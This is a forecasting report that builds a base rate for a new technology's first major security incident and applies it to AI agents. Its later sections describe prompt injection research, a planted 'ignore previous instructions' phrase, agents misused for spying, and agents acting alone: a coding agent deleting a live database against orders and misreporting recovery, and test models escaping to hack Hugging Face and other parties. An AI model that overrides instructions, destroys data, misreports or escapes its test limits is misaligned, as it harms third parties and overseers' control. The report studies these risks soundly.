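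An unrecognised incident is more likely for serverless functions than for voice add-ons. Companies that report a break-in to their cloud accounts often don't say which component the intruder used, so attacks on serverless functions could have affected more than 100 organisations without anyone adding up the cases.

Serverless functions are the only censored case in the main reference class, and their years without a major incident count as a minimum lag. Voice add-ons and contactless cards are excluded because OWASP has no list for them. Both were considered because they seemed to have had no major incident, and adding them for that reason would again select cases by outcome, this time in favour of long lags. They can still be used to test how much the base rate depends on the choice of cases.

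## Combining the cases into a base rate

The main reference class is the first eight technologies in the table, which qualify because OWASP keeps a list of their risks and their adoption can be roughly dated. The other five are used to test how much the result depends on the choice of cases. The lags, and all the estimates based on them, were calculated for this report and not taken from published sources.

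| Technology | Widespread adoption | First proof of concept | First exploitation in the wild | First major incident | Lag from adoption (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web databases | 1999 | 1998 | 2000 | 2005 | 6 |
| Connected devices | 2004 | 2008 | 2009 | 2011 | 7 |
| Mobile apps | 2010 | – | By 2011 | 2011 | 1 |
| Build systems | 2010 | – | By 2017 | 2017 | 7 |
| Package registries | 2013 | 2016 | 2015 | 2021 | 8 |
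| Containers | 2016 | – | By 2021 | 2021 | 5 |
| Smart contracts | 2017 | – | By 2016 | 2016 | −1 |
| Serverless functions | 2018 | – | Unclear | None known | More than 8 |
| Word macros | 1991 | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 5 |
| Browser plug-ins | 1996 | 1996 | By 1999 | 2007 | 11 |
| Browser extensions | 2010 | – | By 2015 | 2015 | 5 |
| Contactless cards | 2015 | – | 2024 | 2025 | 10 |
| Voice-assistant add-ons | 2018 | 2019 | None known | None known | More than 8 |

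A dash means there is no clear date. For connected devices, the publication of the botnet program Hydra stands in for a proof of concept. For browser extensions, the date refers to the deceptive advertising in 2015. That incident did little harm, but it is counted because the Concept virus, which also did little harm, is counted too.

Five technologies have dates for both a proof of concept and a major incident. The gap between the two ranges from two to 11 years, with a median of five. Six technologies have a separate date for the first exploitation in the wild, and their major incidents followed one to eight years later, with a median of 3.5. Because that range is wide, the date of the first small attack is a poor predictor of when a major incident will occur.

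In the main class, the seven known lags range from minus one to eight years, with a median of six. Serverless functions have already gone more than eight years without a major incident, so counting them as the longest lag raises the median to 6.5 years.

### The Kaplan-Meier curve

Censored cases are harder to rank among the 13 technologies. Voice add-ons might have their first major incident after nine years or after 20, so their lag could be shorter or longer than the 11 years for browser plug-ins. The Kaplan-Meier method avoids this problem by counting each technology only for as long as its record lasts. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains the method for cancer researchers, who face the same problem with patients still alive when a study ends.

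Let S(t) be the share of technologies that have had no major incident t years after widespread adoption. At each lag in the data, let n be the number of technologies still at risk just before that point and d the number that then have their first major incident. The estimate is

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all lags up to t.

| Years since adoption | Main class: at risk (n) | Main class: incidents (d) | Main class: S(t) | All 13: at risk (n) | All 13: incidents (d) | All 13: S(t) |
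| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 8 | 1 | 88% | 13 | 1 | 92% |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 75% | 12 | 1 | 85% |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 63% | 11 | 3 | 62% |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 50% | 8 | 1 | 54% |
| 7 | 4 | 2 | 25% | 7 | 2 | 38% |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 13% | 5 | 1 | 31% |
| 10 | – | – | – | 2 | 1 | 15% |
| 11 | – | – | – | 1 | 1 | 0% |

In the main class, the attack on The DAO leaves seven of eight technologies, or 88%, without a major incident. DroidDream removes one of the remaining seven, which lowers the share to 7/8 × 6/7, or 75%. The curve reaches 50% at six years and 25% at seven, so the median again lies between six and seven years. For all 13 technologies, the curve first falls below 50% at seven years.

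Both censored cases drop out after year eight, leaving only contactless cards and browser plug-ins. If the censored cases were excluded from the start, the curve for the other 11 technologies would stand at 18% after eight years instead of 31%. The final 0% depends on browser plug-ins alone, so it is no reason to expect every technology to have a major incident within 11 years.

The curve is very uncertain. The 50% estimate at six years in the main class has an exact 95% confidence interval of 16% to 84%, and the true median could plausibly be anywhere from one to eight years. The usual formula for the uncertainty of a Kaplan-Meier curve would be too optimistic here because it understates the variance in small samples, according to *Methods for Improving the Variance Estimator of the Kaplan–Meier Survival Function*. A 95% interval for a single year also doesn't give 95% confidence in the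 whole curve. In a simulation with 200 subjects in *Confidence bands in survival analysis*, 95% limits calculated separately for each point contained the entire true curve only 38.8% of the time.

### A constant yearly chance

A simpler estimate assumes that the hazard rate never changes. If a group of technologies had k first major incidents in E years at risk, the rate is about k/E per year. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, show how to allow for uncertainty about the true rate. They begin with an assumption that doesn't depend on the unit of time, so counting in months or in decades gives the same answer. After the data are in, each possible rate λ has a weight proportional to λ^(k−1) × e^(−Eλ). The probability of no incident in the next T years is e^(−λT) for a known rate, and averaging it with these weights gives (E/(E+T))^k. The chance of at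 least one incident is therefore

1 − (E/(E+T))^k.

For example, eight incidents in 40 years give a chance of 1 − (40/41)^8, or about 18%, of at least one incident in the next year. When the length of the observation period was fixed in advance, Sevilla and Erdil recommend adding one imaginary incident, which raises the exponent to nine and the chance to about 20%.

The main class has seven incidents in 42 years at risk, which gives a 15% chance of a first major incident within one year, 38% within three and 54% within five. The seven include The DAO, which adds no years at risk because it came before widespread adoption. All 13 technologies together have 11 incidents in 81 years, which gives 13% within one year and 48% within five. The 95% range for the main class's underlying rate is 7% to 31% a year, even if every date is right and the cases are independent.

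### When the hazard changes over time

The cases don't fit a constant hazard well. Leaving out smart contracts, technologies in the main class had one major incident in a combined 25 years at risk during their first four years after adoption, or about 4% a year. They had five in the 17 years at risk after that, or about 29% a year. If the hazard were constant, so few early incidents would occur only about 4% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the four-year dividing line was chosen after looking at the data, and counting The DAO as an early incident would double the early rate to 8%. But the five additional technologies fit the same pattern, with no major incidents in their first four years and four later.

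A constant hazard of 15% a year is therefore probably too high for a technology that has just come into wide use and too low for one that has been in wide use for five years.

The chance of a major incident may grow with adoption. A technology with 50% adoption offers attackers more victims than one with 10%, so a year at 50% should count for more in the base rate. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used a similar approach to forecast when AI would match people at virtually any cognitive task. Davidson counted growth in the number of researchers or in computing power, as well as years without success, so a period of fast growth contained more chances to succeed.

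Suppose, with invented numbers, that adoption starts at 10% and rises by ten percentage points a year, and that the hazard is 2% a year for every ten points of adoption. The hazard is then 2% in the first year, 10% in the fifth and 20% in the tenth. The chance of a major incident is 26% within five years and 67% within ten. A constant hazard with the same ten-year chance would give 42% within five years. If exposure is growing, a near-term forecast for a young technology should therefore be lower than a constant hazard implies, and the forecast should rise as the technology spreads.

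Browser plug-ins spread faster than almost anything else in the table but had the longest known lag. For years, attackers had easier targets than plug-ins, and a model based only on adoption doesn't account for that.

The hazard can also rise and fall within weeks. *Joint Hacking and Latent Hazard Rate Estimation* (2016) describes attacks on websites that ran one version of the publishing software WordPress. A few early break-ins looked like a small test, and a much larger campaign began after a few quiet weeks. The hazard from a single flaw is often highest around the time the flaw is published. A major incident in a new technology usually requires several other things first, such as a way to make money, so there is no reason to expect its hazard to follow the same pattern.

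### Technologies that have had no incident

Forecasters often need to estimate the yearly chance of a major incident for a technology that has never had one. Dividing the number of incidents by the number of years gives zero, which is too confident. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by putting the chance for the next year at 1/(n + 2) after n years without an incident. According to *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026), the rule assumes that, before any data are observed, every yearly chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Jeffreys's alternative puts more weight on chances near 0 and 100% and gives 0.5/(n + 1).

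One fault of Laplace's rule here is that its answer depends on how one divides up time. In an example from Sevilla and Erdil, a region has had no earthquake for a decade. If the decade counts as one trial, the chance of an earthquake in the next decade is 33%, but if each year counts as a trial, it is 48%. Their formula for this situation is 1 − E/(E+T), where E is the time observed so far and T is the time ahead. It gives 50% however one divides the time.

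The other fault is that the rule starts too high. It gives any new technology a 50% chance of a major incident in its first year, although only two of the eight in the main class had one that early. Davidson's remedy is to take the first year's chance from comparable cases. If that chance is 1/N, the chance after n years without an incident is

1/(N + n/v),

where v is a number of imaginary past incidents, which Davidson calls virtual successes. A larger v means more confidence in the starting figure, so quiet years change it less.

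Serverless functions have gone about eight years without a major incident. Across the other seven technologies in the main class, the yearly chance of a first major incident is 18%, so N is about 5.5.

| Method | Chance of a first major incident next year |
| --- | --- |
| Jeffreys's alternative | 6% |
| Davidson's formula, v = 1 | 7% |
| Laplace's rule | 10% |
| Sevilla and Erdil's formula | 11% |
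| Davidson's formula, v = 10 | 16% |

The choice of v made little difference to Davidson's forecasts. With a starting chance of 1 in 300 a year, increasing v from 1 to 10 raised the probability of success by 2036 only from 4.2% to 5.1%. Here the starting chance is much higher, so eight years without a major incident are more surprising and v matters much more. v should be lower the more technologies differ in how exposed they are. The cases vary widely, which favours a low value.

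A rising hazard leads to the opposite conclusion. If attackers usually need five years or more to start exploiting a new surface, serverless functions have just been through their most dangerous years so far, and the chance of a first major incident next year could be well above 16%. Eight years without one may mean that serverless functions are safer than the other surfaces or that an incident is overdue, and 13 cases are too few to tell which.

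*Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) derives the "rule of three", which says that if an event has not happened in n trials, its probability per trial is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Eight years without a major incident therefore give an upper limit of about 38% per year. The approximation is meant for small probabilities, and the exact limit is 31%. So even if the hazard is constant, eight years without a major incident don't rule out a chance of nearly one in three each year.

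### How much the choices matter

The next table compares the median lag under the usual definitions with the median after one change. Each test uses only the technologies with suitable dates, so the median under the usual definitions differs from row to row.

| Change | Technologies | Usual median (years) | New median (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start at 1% adoption | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Start at 25% adoption | 5 | 7 | 4 |
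| Start at first release | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Start at first proof of concept | 6 | 7.5 | 6 |
| Thresholds ten times higher | 10 | 7.5 | 9 |
| Thresholds ten times lower | 10 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Notice test | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Earliest plausible incidents | 8 | 6.5 | 5 |
| Latest plausible incidents | 8 | 6.5 | 8 |

The adoption cut-off matters most. Moving it from 1% to 25% shortens the median delay by six years, so a forecaster has to measure a new technology's adoption the same way it was measured for the past cases.

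The size thresholds matter less than one might expect. Raising them tenfold, for instance to a million devices or $100 million, changes nothing for connected devices, build systems, browser plug-ins and browser extensions, whose first major incidents were already that large. With the higher thresholds, the first major incident becomes Melissa for macros (eight years after adoption), Heartland for web databases (nine) and the second version of Shai-Hulud for package registries (12), and contactless cards become a censored case. Lowering the thresholds adds events such as the psyb0t botnet and the card thefts the FBI reported in 2001. Both tests leave out mobile apps, containers and smart contracts because their larger incidents have not been dated.

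The notice test gives a similar median but moves single cases a long way, such as connected devices from seven years to 12.

The last two rows cover the main class and change the disputed cases together. The early version uses the 2001 card thefts, psyb0t and the 2018 attacks on npm. The late version uses Heartland, Mirai, the second Shai-Hulud and the Parity wallet theft. Assuming a constant hazard, the yearly chance of a first major incident is 19% in the early version and 12% in the late one.

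No single case determines the result. Leaving out each of the eight in turn gives a median of either six or seven years. The yearly chance of a first major incident ranges from 13%, when either smart contracts or mobile apps are left out, to 18%, when serverless functions are left out.

### Problems that the tests do not cover

Those tests vary the dates but take the list of technologies as given. The hardest choice in making that list is how broadly to define a technology. If the class is popular software components such as Log4j, the hazard is probably no more than about 0.5% a year, roughly 30 times lower than in the main class. A forecaster could defend either class for a new product, depending on whether it gives attackers a new way in or is one more piece of software. Davidson handles such disagreements by making an estimate from each plausible class and weighting it by relevance. The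 weights are judgement calls, but other people can see and dispute them.

Hindsight also influenced both the list of cases and their dates. People often write OWASP's lists after an attack, so technologies that nobody attacked are less likely to have a list, and their absence would make the estimated lags too short. A technology's famous incident is also easier to find than an earlier one that people have forgotten, and using the later date makes the lag too long.

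Kaplan-Meier estimates also assume that incidents happen independently, but the same criminals, markets and tools were behind several of these. *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* (2014) describes types of malware replacing one another. Viruses that spread on disks dominated until about 1996, and macro viruses then grew fastest until better defences made them decline. If attackers move from one target to the next, a technology's lag depends partly on what else they could attack at the time. Build systems, package registries, containers and serverless functions also share many users, and stolen cloud passwords are useful against several of them. If the eight main cases contain only as much information as four independent ones, the 95% range for the yearly rate widens from 7–31% to 4–38%.

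Some major incidents have probably gone unnoticed, which makes the measured lags too long. Even for single flaws, which specialists track closely, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy call the recorded exploitation dates "upper bounds at best". Elovici and Rokach argue that whole types of attack can exist long before anyone names them. If serverless functions had an unnoticed major incident in 2022, for example, the median for the main class would fall from 6.5 years to 5.5 and the yearly chance would rise from 15% to 19%.

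Survival methods also require that censored cases be as likely as the others to have an incident later. Medical studies fail this requirement when patients drop out because a drug is making them ill. Serverless functions meet it, because they are censored only by the count stopping in December 2026. Voice add-ons may not, because Google closed most of its system in 2023, so the last few years carried less risk than the eight years in the table suggest.

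### Whether lags have become shorter

By some measures, attackers now exploit new flaws much faster than they did in 2018, which might suggest that the time from a technology's adoption to its first major incident has also shrunk.

The table doesn't show that lags have become shorter over time. The median lag is 6.5 years for the four technologies that came into wide use before 2010 and seven years for the nine that did so in 2010 or later. The newer group includes the two shortest lags, for smart contracts and mobile apps, but also the ten-year lag for contactless cards and both censored cases.

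Comparing only completed lags would be misleading, because recent technologies would count only if their first major incident came quickly. The median for the newer group would be five years, because a technology adopted in 2018 can't yet have a completed lag of ten.

With four cases in one group and nine in the other, a real change of two or three years could easily go undetected. But faster exploitation of individual flaws would shorten the lag by only weeks or months. For a large reduction, attackers would have to take an interest in new technologies sooner, as they did with smart contracts.

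## AI agents: adoption, attacks and incidents so far

AI agents have been in wide use only since about 2025, and most of the technologies used to calculate the base rate had no major incident so soon after adoption. People knew how to manipulate language models well before then, and criminals and spies have since used agents in attacks. By December 2026, one agent incident had made news around the world, although it involved no attacker and fairly few victims.

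### When agents came into wide use

In September 2022 Riley Goodside, a data scientist, showed that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 would ignore its instructions if the text it was processing contained a command to do so. Days later the programmer Simon Willison named the weakness prompt injection, after SQL injection. The same month, Twitter users took over an automated account that posted about remote work by replying to it with new instructions. This counts as the first exploitation in the wild, though it did little more than embarrass the account's owner.

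ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. In February 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described how an attacker could plant instructions in a web page for a model to read later. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker doesn't type the instructions to the model directly.

Chatbot adoption is a poor measure of agent adoption. A chatbot that only writes answers can mislead its user, but it can't delete files or send emails. The boundary is blurry, because a chatbot that searches the web already uses a tool and reads text from strangers. Counting such chatbots as agents would move the date of widespread adoption back to 2023 or 2024.

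Early agents, such as Auto-GPT, a free program released in March 2023, attracted hobbyists but often failed to finish their tasks. Companies began selling agents widely in 2025. OpenAI released Operator, which controls a browser, in January and the coding agent Codex in May. Anthropic previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February and made it generally available in May. Perplexity released Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, in July.

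*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey from that year by the consulting firm McKinsey, in which 88% of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business and 62% were experimenting with agents. The 62% overstates regular use, because in McKinsey's breakdown 39% of organisations had only begun to experiment, while 23% were expanding their use of an agent somewhere in the organisation.

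Among individuals, programmers were early adopters. About 31% of the developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey used agents at least occasionally, and 14% used them every day. Good figures for the general public are scarce because most surveys don't separate agents from chatbots.

Agents probably passed 1% adoption in 2023 or 2024 and 25% in about 2026. A reasonable date for widespread adoption is 2025, give or take a year, so by December 2026 agents had been in wide use for one to two years.

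### How often planted instructions work

Dziemian and colleagues used a public competition with $40,000 in prizes to measure how well AI agents resist prompt injection. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition over three weeks with AI companies and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. It covered 13 models and 41 scenarios. The agent used tools such as email or online shopping in 18 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and controlled a computer through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard in eight.

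In each scenario, the agent had an ordinary task and the contestant wrote part of the material it would read. In one, a user asked the agent to check for urgent emails, and the contestant wrote a marketing message in the mailbox. The message had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer to the user contained no hint of it.

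The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's general ability was only weakly related to its resistance to attack. The paper's authors include employees of several companies that made the models, but contestants saw random labels instead of model names, so they couldn't favor a particular company.

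Contestants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers seldom have either advantage, so Dziemian and colleagues treat these percentages as an upper limit on the success rate of single-message attacks.

But a low rate per attempt gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. At 0.5%, one attempt in 200 works, and an attacker could look for that one on their own copy of the agent before sending it to thousands of mailboxes. Some strategies in the competition worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against models from several companies. Successes also kept growing in proportion to attempts, so the contestants weren't running out of ideas. The models were from 2025, and most ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the exact rates may not apply to agents in use in late 2026.

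### Planted instructions on live websites

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) reports prompt injections found on public web pages rather than in competitions. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of a public copy of the web from October 2025, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They added results from two search engines that catalogue internet-connected machines, then removed tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discussed prompt injection. This left 15,387 planted prompts on 11,722 pages.

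Planted prompts appeared on about one page in 124,000 in the copy of the web, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. About 70% of the prompts were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as comments in its code.

Few of these prompts resemble the attacks in the competition. Website operators wrote 81% of the prompts in the copy of the web for their own sites, often to keep AI systems away. Of all the prompts, about 4,000 were meant to protect a page's content from AI systems, and about 3,000 were meant to reveal whether a visitor was a bot. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers. Around 1,500 prompts were meant to influence models' answers about a person, product or topic, for example by declaring a page the only source to trust.

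Khodayari and Acharya also tested whether the prompts worked, by having 13 models summarise web pages in 5,200 trials. Smaller models followed the prompts up to 8% of the time when given a page as plain text. When the page kept its original structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. A spoiled summary does little harm, however, and the trials didn't test whether planted text could make an agent spend money or send out files.

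The study is good evidence that few people were planting crude prompts on public websites in late 2025, but much weaker evidence about skilled attackers, who can avoid well-known phrases. Someone who wants an agent to leak a company's data would also be more likely to use an email or a shared document, which would not appear in a copy of the public web.

### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 publicly reported events from 2022 to 5 September 2026. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 types of source, including security advisories, academic papers and court records, and merged reports of the same event. The events range from attacks on agents to demonstrations that harmed nobody. The registry classes 184 records as realised harm, a label it uses only if a real party suffered a real consequence.

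| How the event became known | Records | With realised harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw reported by researchers or the product's maker | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Only five of the 285 records in the last two rows involved actual harm. In one of those five, a researcher's code ran on the computers of 16 people who had not agreed to take part.

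Harm occurred in 184 of the registry's 487 reports, or 38%, but Kumar and colleagues warn against treating this as the rate at which agents cause harm. That rate can't be calculated from the registry, which counts published reports, because nobody knows how many agents are running without trouble. The percentage also depends on how much researchers publish. If they had reported another 285 demonstrations without harm, it would have fallen to 24% even though agents were just as dangerous.

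Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system took the action, 24% involved realised harm. One independent research website supplied 75 of these records, none involving realised harm, and excluding them raises the share to 31%. Companies also rarely report attacks that their safeguards stopped. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could influence what they collected.

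The registry can't be used to tell whether a major incident has happened either, because an event with one victim and a campaign with thousands each get one record. Some records also fall outside the definition of an agent used here. For example, 43 of the 184 harmful events involved autonomous machines in the physical world that don't use generative AI.

The registry shows that agents have already caused harm outside demonstrations, both with and without an attacker. The next table therefore applies the size thresholds and the notice test to each of the best-known events.

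| Event | Kind | Known size | Passes a size threshold | Passes the notice test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Agent as target | No known victims | No | No |
| Malicious OpenClaw add-ons, early 2026 | Agent as target | At least 341 add-ons | Unknown | No |
| Cline, February 2026 | Agent as target | About 4,000 downloads | Probably, but through a package registry | No |
| Nx, August 2025 | Agent as tool | More than 2,000 accounts | Probably, but agents were not essential | No |
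| Spying campaign, disclosed November 2025 | Agent as tool | About 30 targets | No | Arguably |
| Spanish data breach, reported September 2026 | Agent as tool | One known organisation | No sign of it | No |
| Replit, July 2025 | Agent acting alone | One customer | No | No |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Agent acting alone | 41 servers | No | Yes |

### Attacks on agents

Researchers disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, in June 2025. An email with planted instructions could make Copilot send confidential data to an outsider while answering an ordinary question from its user, even if the user clicked on nothing in the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw. One paper's title calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, but Kumar and colleagues classify it as a demonstration because there is no documented harm to a customer.

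Criminals attacked users of OpenClaw, a free personal agent that became popular in January 2026. People run it on their own computers and often connect it to their email, calendar and files. They can extend it with add-ons, called skills, from a public website. In early February the security company Koi checked 2,857 of these add-ons and found that 341 were malicious. Most belonged to one campaign, which used the add-ons' instructions to get users to first install another program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency.

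Nobody has published a reliable count of the victims. The campaign would have passed the threshold of 100 organisations if it had affected one organisation for every three or four malicious add-ons. That is possible, but many OpenClaw users were individuals experimenting at home. The ua-parser-js package's normal traffic gave a basis for estimating the effect of its hijack. OpenClaw is best treated as a possible major incident because there is no similar basis for an estimate here.

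The attack on the coding agent Cline is harder to classify. Cline's developers used an AI agent to sort bug reports from the public. On 9 February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan explained that an attacker could take control of this agent by putting instructions in the title of a bug report, and could then steal the credentials for publishing Cline. On 17 February someone used a stolen credential to publish a tampered version of Cline on npm. It stayed available for about eight hours and silently installed OpenClaw, which is not itself malicious, on the computers of people who downloaded it.

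The tampered version was downloaded about 4,000 times. News reports often reported this as 4,000 machines, but the true number is probably lower because automated systems also download packages. If each affected organisation accounted for ten downloads, as in the estimate for ua-parser-js, the attack reached 400 organisations, which is enough to pass a threshold for a major incident.

I would still not count the Cline incident as the first major attack on agents. The weakness in an agent exposed only one company, Cline's developer. The thousands of computers were exposed because npm delivers new versions to everyone who requests them, and the same would have happened if the attacker had stolen the credential with a phishing email. I left the 2006 MySpace advertisement out of the plug-in cases for a similar reason. But this is a judgement call, and counting Cline would give agents a lag of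 only about one year.

Attacks on agents are therefore best recorded as a censored case, with one to two years at risk and no clear major incident so far. This fits both the work-averse model and the usual base-rate pattern.

### Attacks that use agents

Attackers began using agents on a noticeable scale in the summer of 2025. In August, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to break into at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and government bodies, and extort money from them. The same month, attackers published tampered versions of Nx, a tool for building software, on npm. The malicious code looked for AI coding agents on each victim's computer and used them to search for passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

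The security company Wiz counted more than 2,000 affected GitHub accounts in the Nx attack, so the attack probably hit over 100 organisations. Agents were not essential to it, because the malicious code also collected passwords and tokens without their help. Some agents also refused its instructions. The incident is better seen as another attack through a package registry, in which agents played a minor role.

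The best-known case came to light on 13 November 2025, when Anthropic announced that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group divided the work into small steps and told Claude that the work was legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that only a small number of the break-ins succeeded. Some of the passwords that Claude reported finding did not work.

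The campaign had about 30 targets, well short of 100 organisations, and no figure for losses is public. Whether it meets the notice test is harder to judge. Large newspapers and broadcasters in several countries covered the announcement, and a committee of the US Congress asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify. But it was a main story mostly in the technology press, and an invitation to testify is not an emergency response.

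In September 2026 the Spanish data protection agency announced the first breach in Spain in which an AI agent had taken personal data. *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the agent scanned files, logged in, and then searched for weaknesses by itself. It used what it found to change personal data and view invoices. The agency had not finished its investigation, and it did not name the organisation or say how many people were affected. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) therefore describes the agent's role as an allegation.

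The Spanish case came about a year after Anthropic's first reports, so it is weak evidence of when such attacks began. Victims usually can't tell whether the intruder was a person, an ordinary program or an agent. The best evidence often comes from the company that runs the model, because it can read what the attacker typed. Attackers who run a free model on their own computers leave no such record, and large attacks using these models may already have happened without anyone recognising them.

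### Agents that cause harm on their own

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database. The customer, investor Jason Lemkin, was testing the agent and had repeatedly told it not to change anything. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Lemkin recovered it, and Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to separate test databases from live ones.

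The incident affected one customer, far below the threshold of 100 organisations for a major incident. The database held entries on about 1,200 companies, but those companies lost nothing themselves.

Deleted databases are typical of this kind of incident because an agent can usually access only what its owner has given it. Agents that break into other people's systems can do much wider harm, and they first became a public concern in July 2026.

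### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for download. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into its systems while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack, according to a timeline compiled by Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The models were looking for the answers to the test, for which OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards.

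Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. It knew then that an AI agent was responsible, but not whose agent it was. OpenAI identified its own models as responsible on 21 July.

Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026), citing OpenAI's technical account, reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained some internal data and passwords for live systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents also used four accounts on four other online services, two of them only to read data.

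Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials and reported the incident to the police. It advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. OpenAI shut down the research model that had done most of the damage and tightened its internal controls, which slowed its research. It also delayed the release of its next model, Astra.

By size, this was not a major incident. Forty-one servers is far below 100,000 devices, and Hugging Face and the four other services are far fewer than 100 organisations. No figure for losses is public. Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*), but that was to help with future defences and does not measure the damage. The incident would count as major if the agents had taken customers' data, since Hugging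 Face has millions of users. The company was still checking whether they had when it made its first announcement.

The incident passes the notice test because of its press coverage. Axios published *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) on the day of OpenAI's announcement, and Fortune (2026) called the news "something terrifying" the next day. Reuters reported new details a week later. CBS News was still treating it as an important story in August, in *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). Most of these outlets are American, but with Reuters they are enough to pass the test.

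The government's response would not have been enough on its own, because it was ordinary oversight. The White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August. In September a Senate subcommittee opened an investigation, and its chair, Josh Hawley, called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). After Log4Shell, by contrast, CISA ordered federal agencies to act immediately.

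Two members of Congress also introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and used the intrusion as an example. Under the bill, large developers would need a way to shut down their most powerful models on the government's orders. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before anyone outside the companies knew of the intrusion, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The incident therefore helped promote the bill but did not cause it. The bill's reporting requirement for serious events excludes those that happen during structured testing, so it might not have covered this incident.

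By the notice test, the Hugging Face intrusion in 2026 was therefore the first major incident involving agents, about one year after widespread adoption. This lag is not directly comparable with the lag for macros or connected devices, because there was no attacker. The most important model involved was a research prototype that no customer had used, so adoption had almost no effect on when the intrusion happened. A human intruder who reached 41 servers and copied four repositories would also probably have received much less attention.

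### Similar incidents and a possible larger total

Other companies then reported similar events. Sabin writes that Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) announced that two outside companies testing its models had also seen activity exceed the intended limits.

In early September, researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, an old German website for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The damage was slight, but outsiders had to reconstruct what happened from the wiki's edit history. Such incidents can evidently stay hidden when only the company responsible has full records.

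By late September OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations affected by its models during training and tests, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). In some cases the models got around access controls or used exposed passwords, while in others they only made unwanted posts. The review was still going on. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the intrusion into Hugging Face as the most severe case found so far.

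This count could matter more for the size thresholds than any single event. OpenAI's cases should be added together, as the separate outbreaks of Concept were. If the total passes 100 organisations, agents acting alone will also have had a major incident by size, even if no new cases occur. "Dozens" is too vague to show how close the total already is.

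## Expert forecasts of AI agent incidents and their results

Specialists who predicted a large incident with AI agents mostly expected prompt injection to cause it. But the first agent incident to make international news, the intrusion into Hugging Face, was an accident during a company's own tests. Such forecasts are useful evidence of how well experts judge the lag only if they include a deadline, so that they can be proven wrong, and a probability, so that readers can tell whether the forecaster was overconfident.

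### A poll of researchers in 2025

In spring 2025, Matthew Jagielski asked colleagues at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, for the worst outcome they expected from prompt injection that year. *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll* (Jagielski, 2025) lists 22 participants from ETH Zurich, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several American universities. Most worked on security or privacy, and some gave more than one answer.

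| Expected outcome | People | Closest known event by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A coding agent adds malicious code | 12 | Cline, February 2026 |
| An agent leaks private data | 11 | EchoLeak, June 2025, with no known victims |
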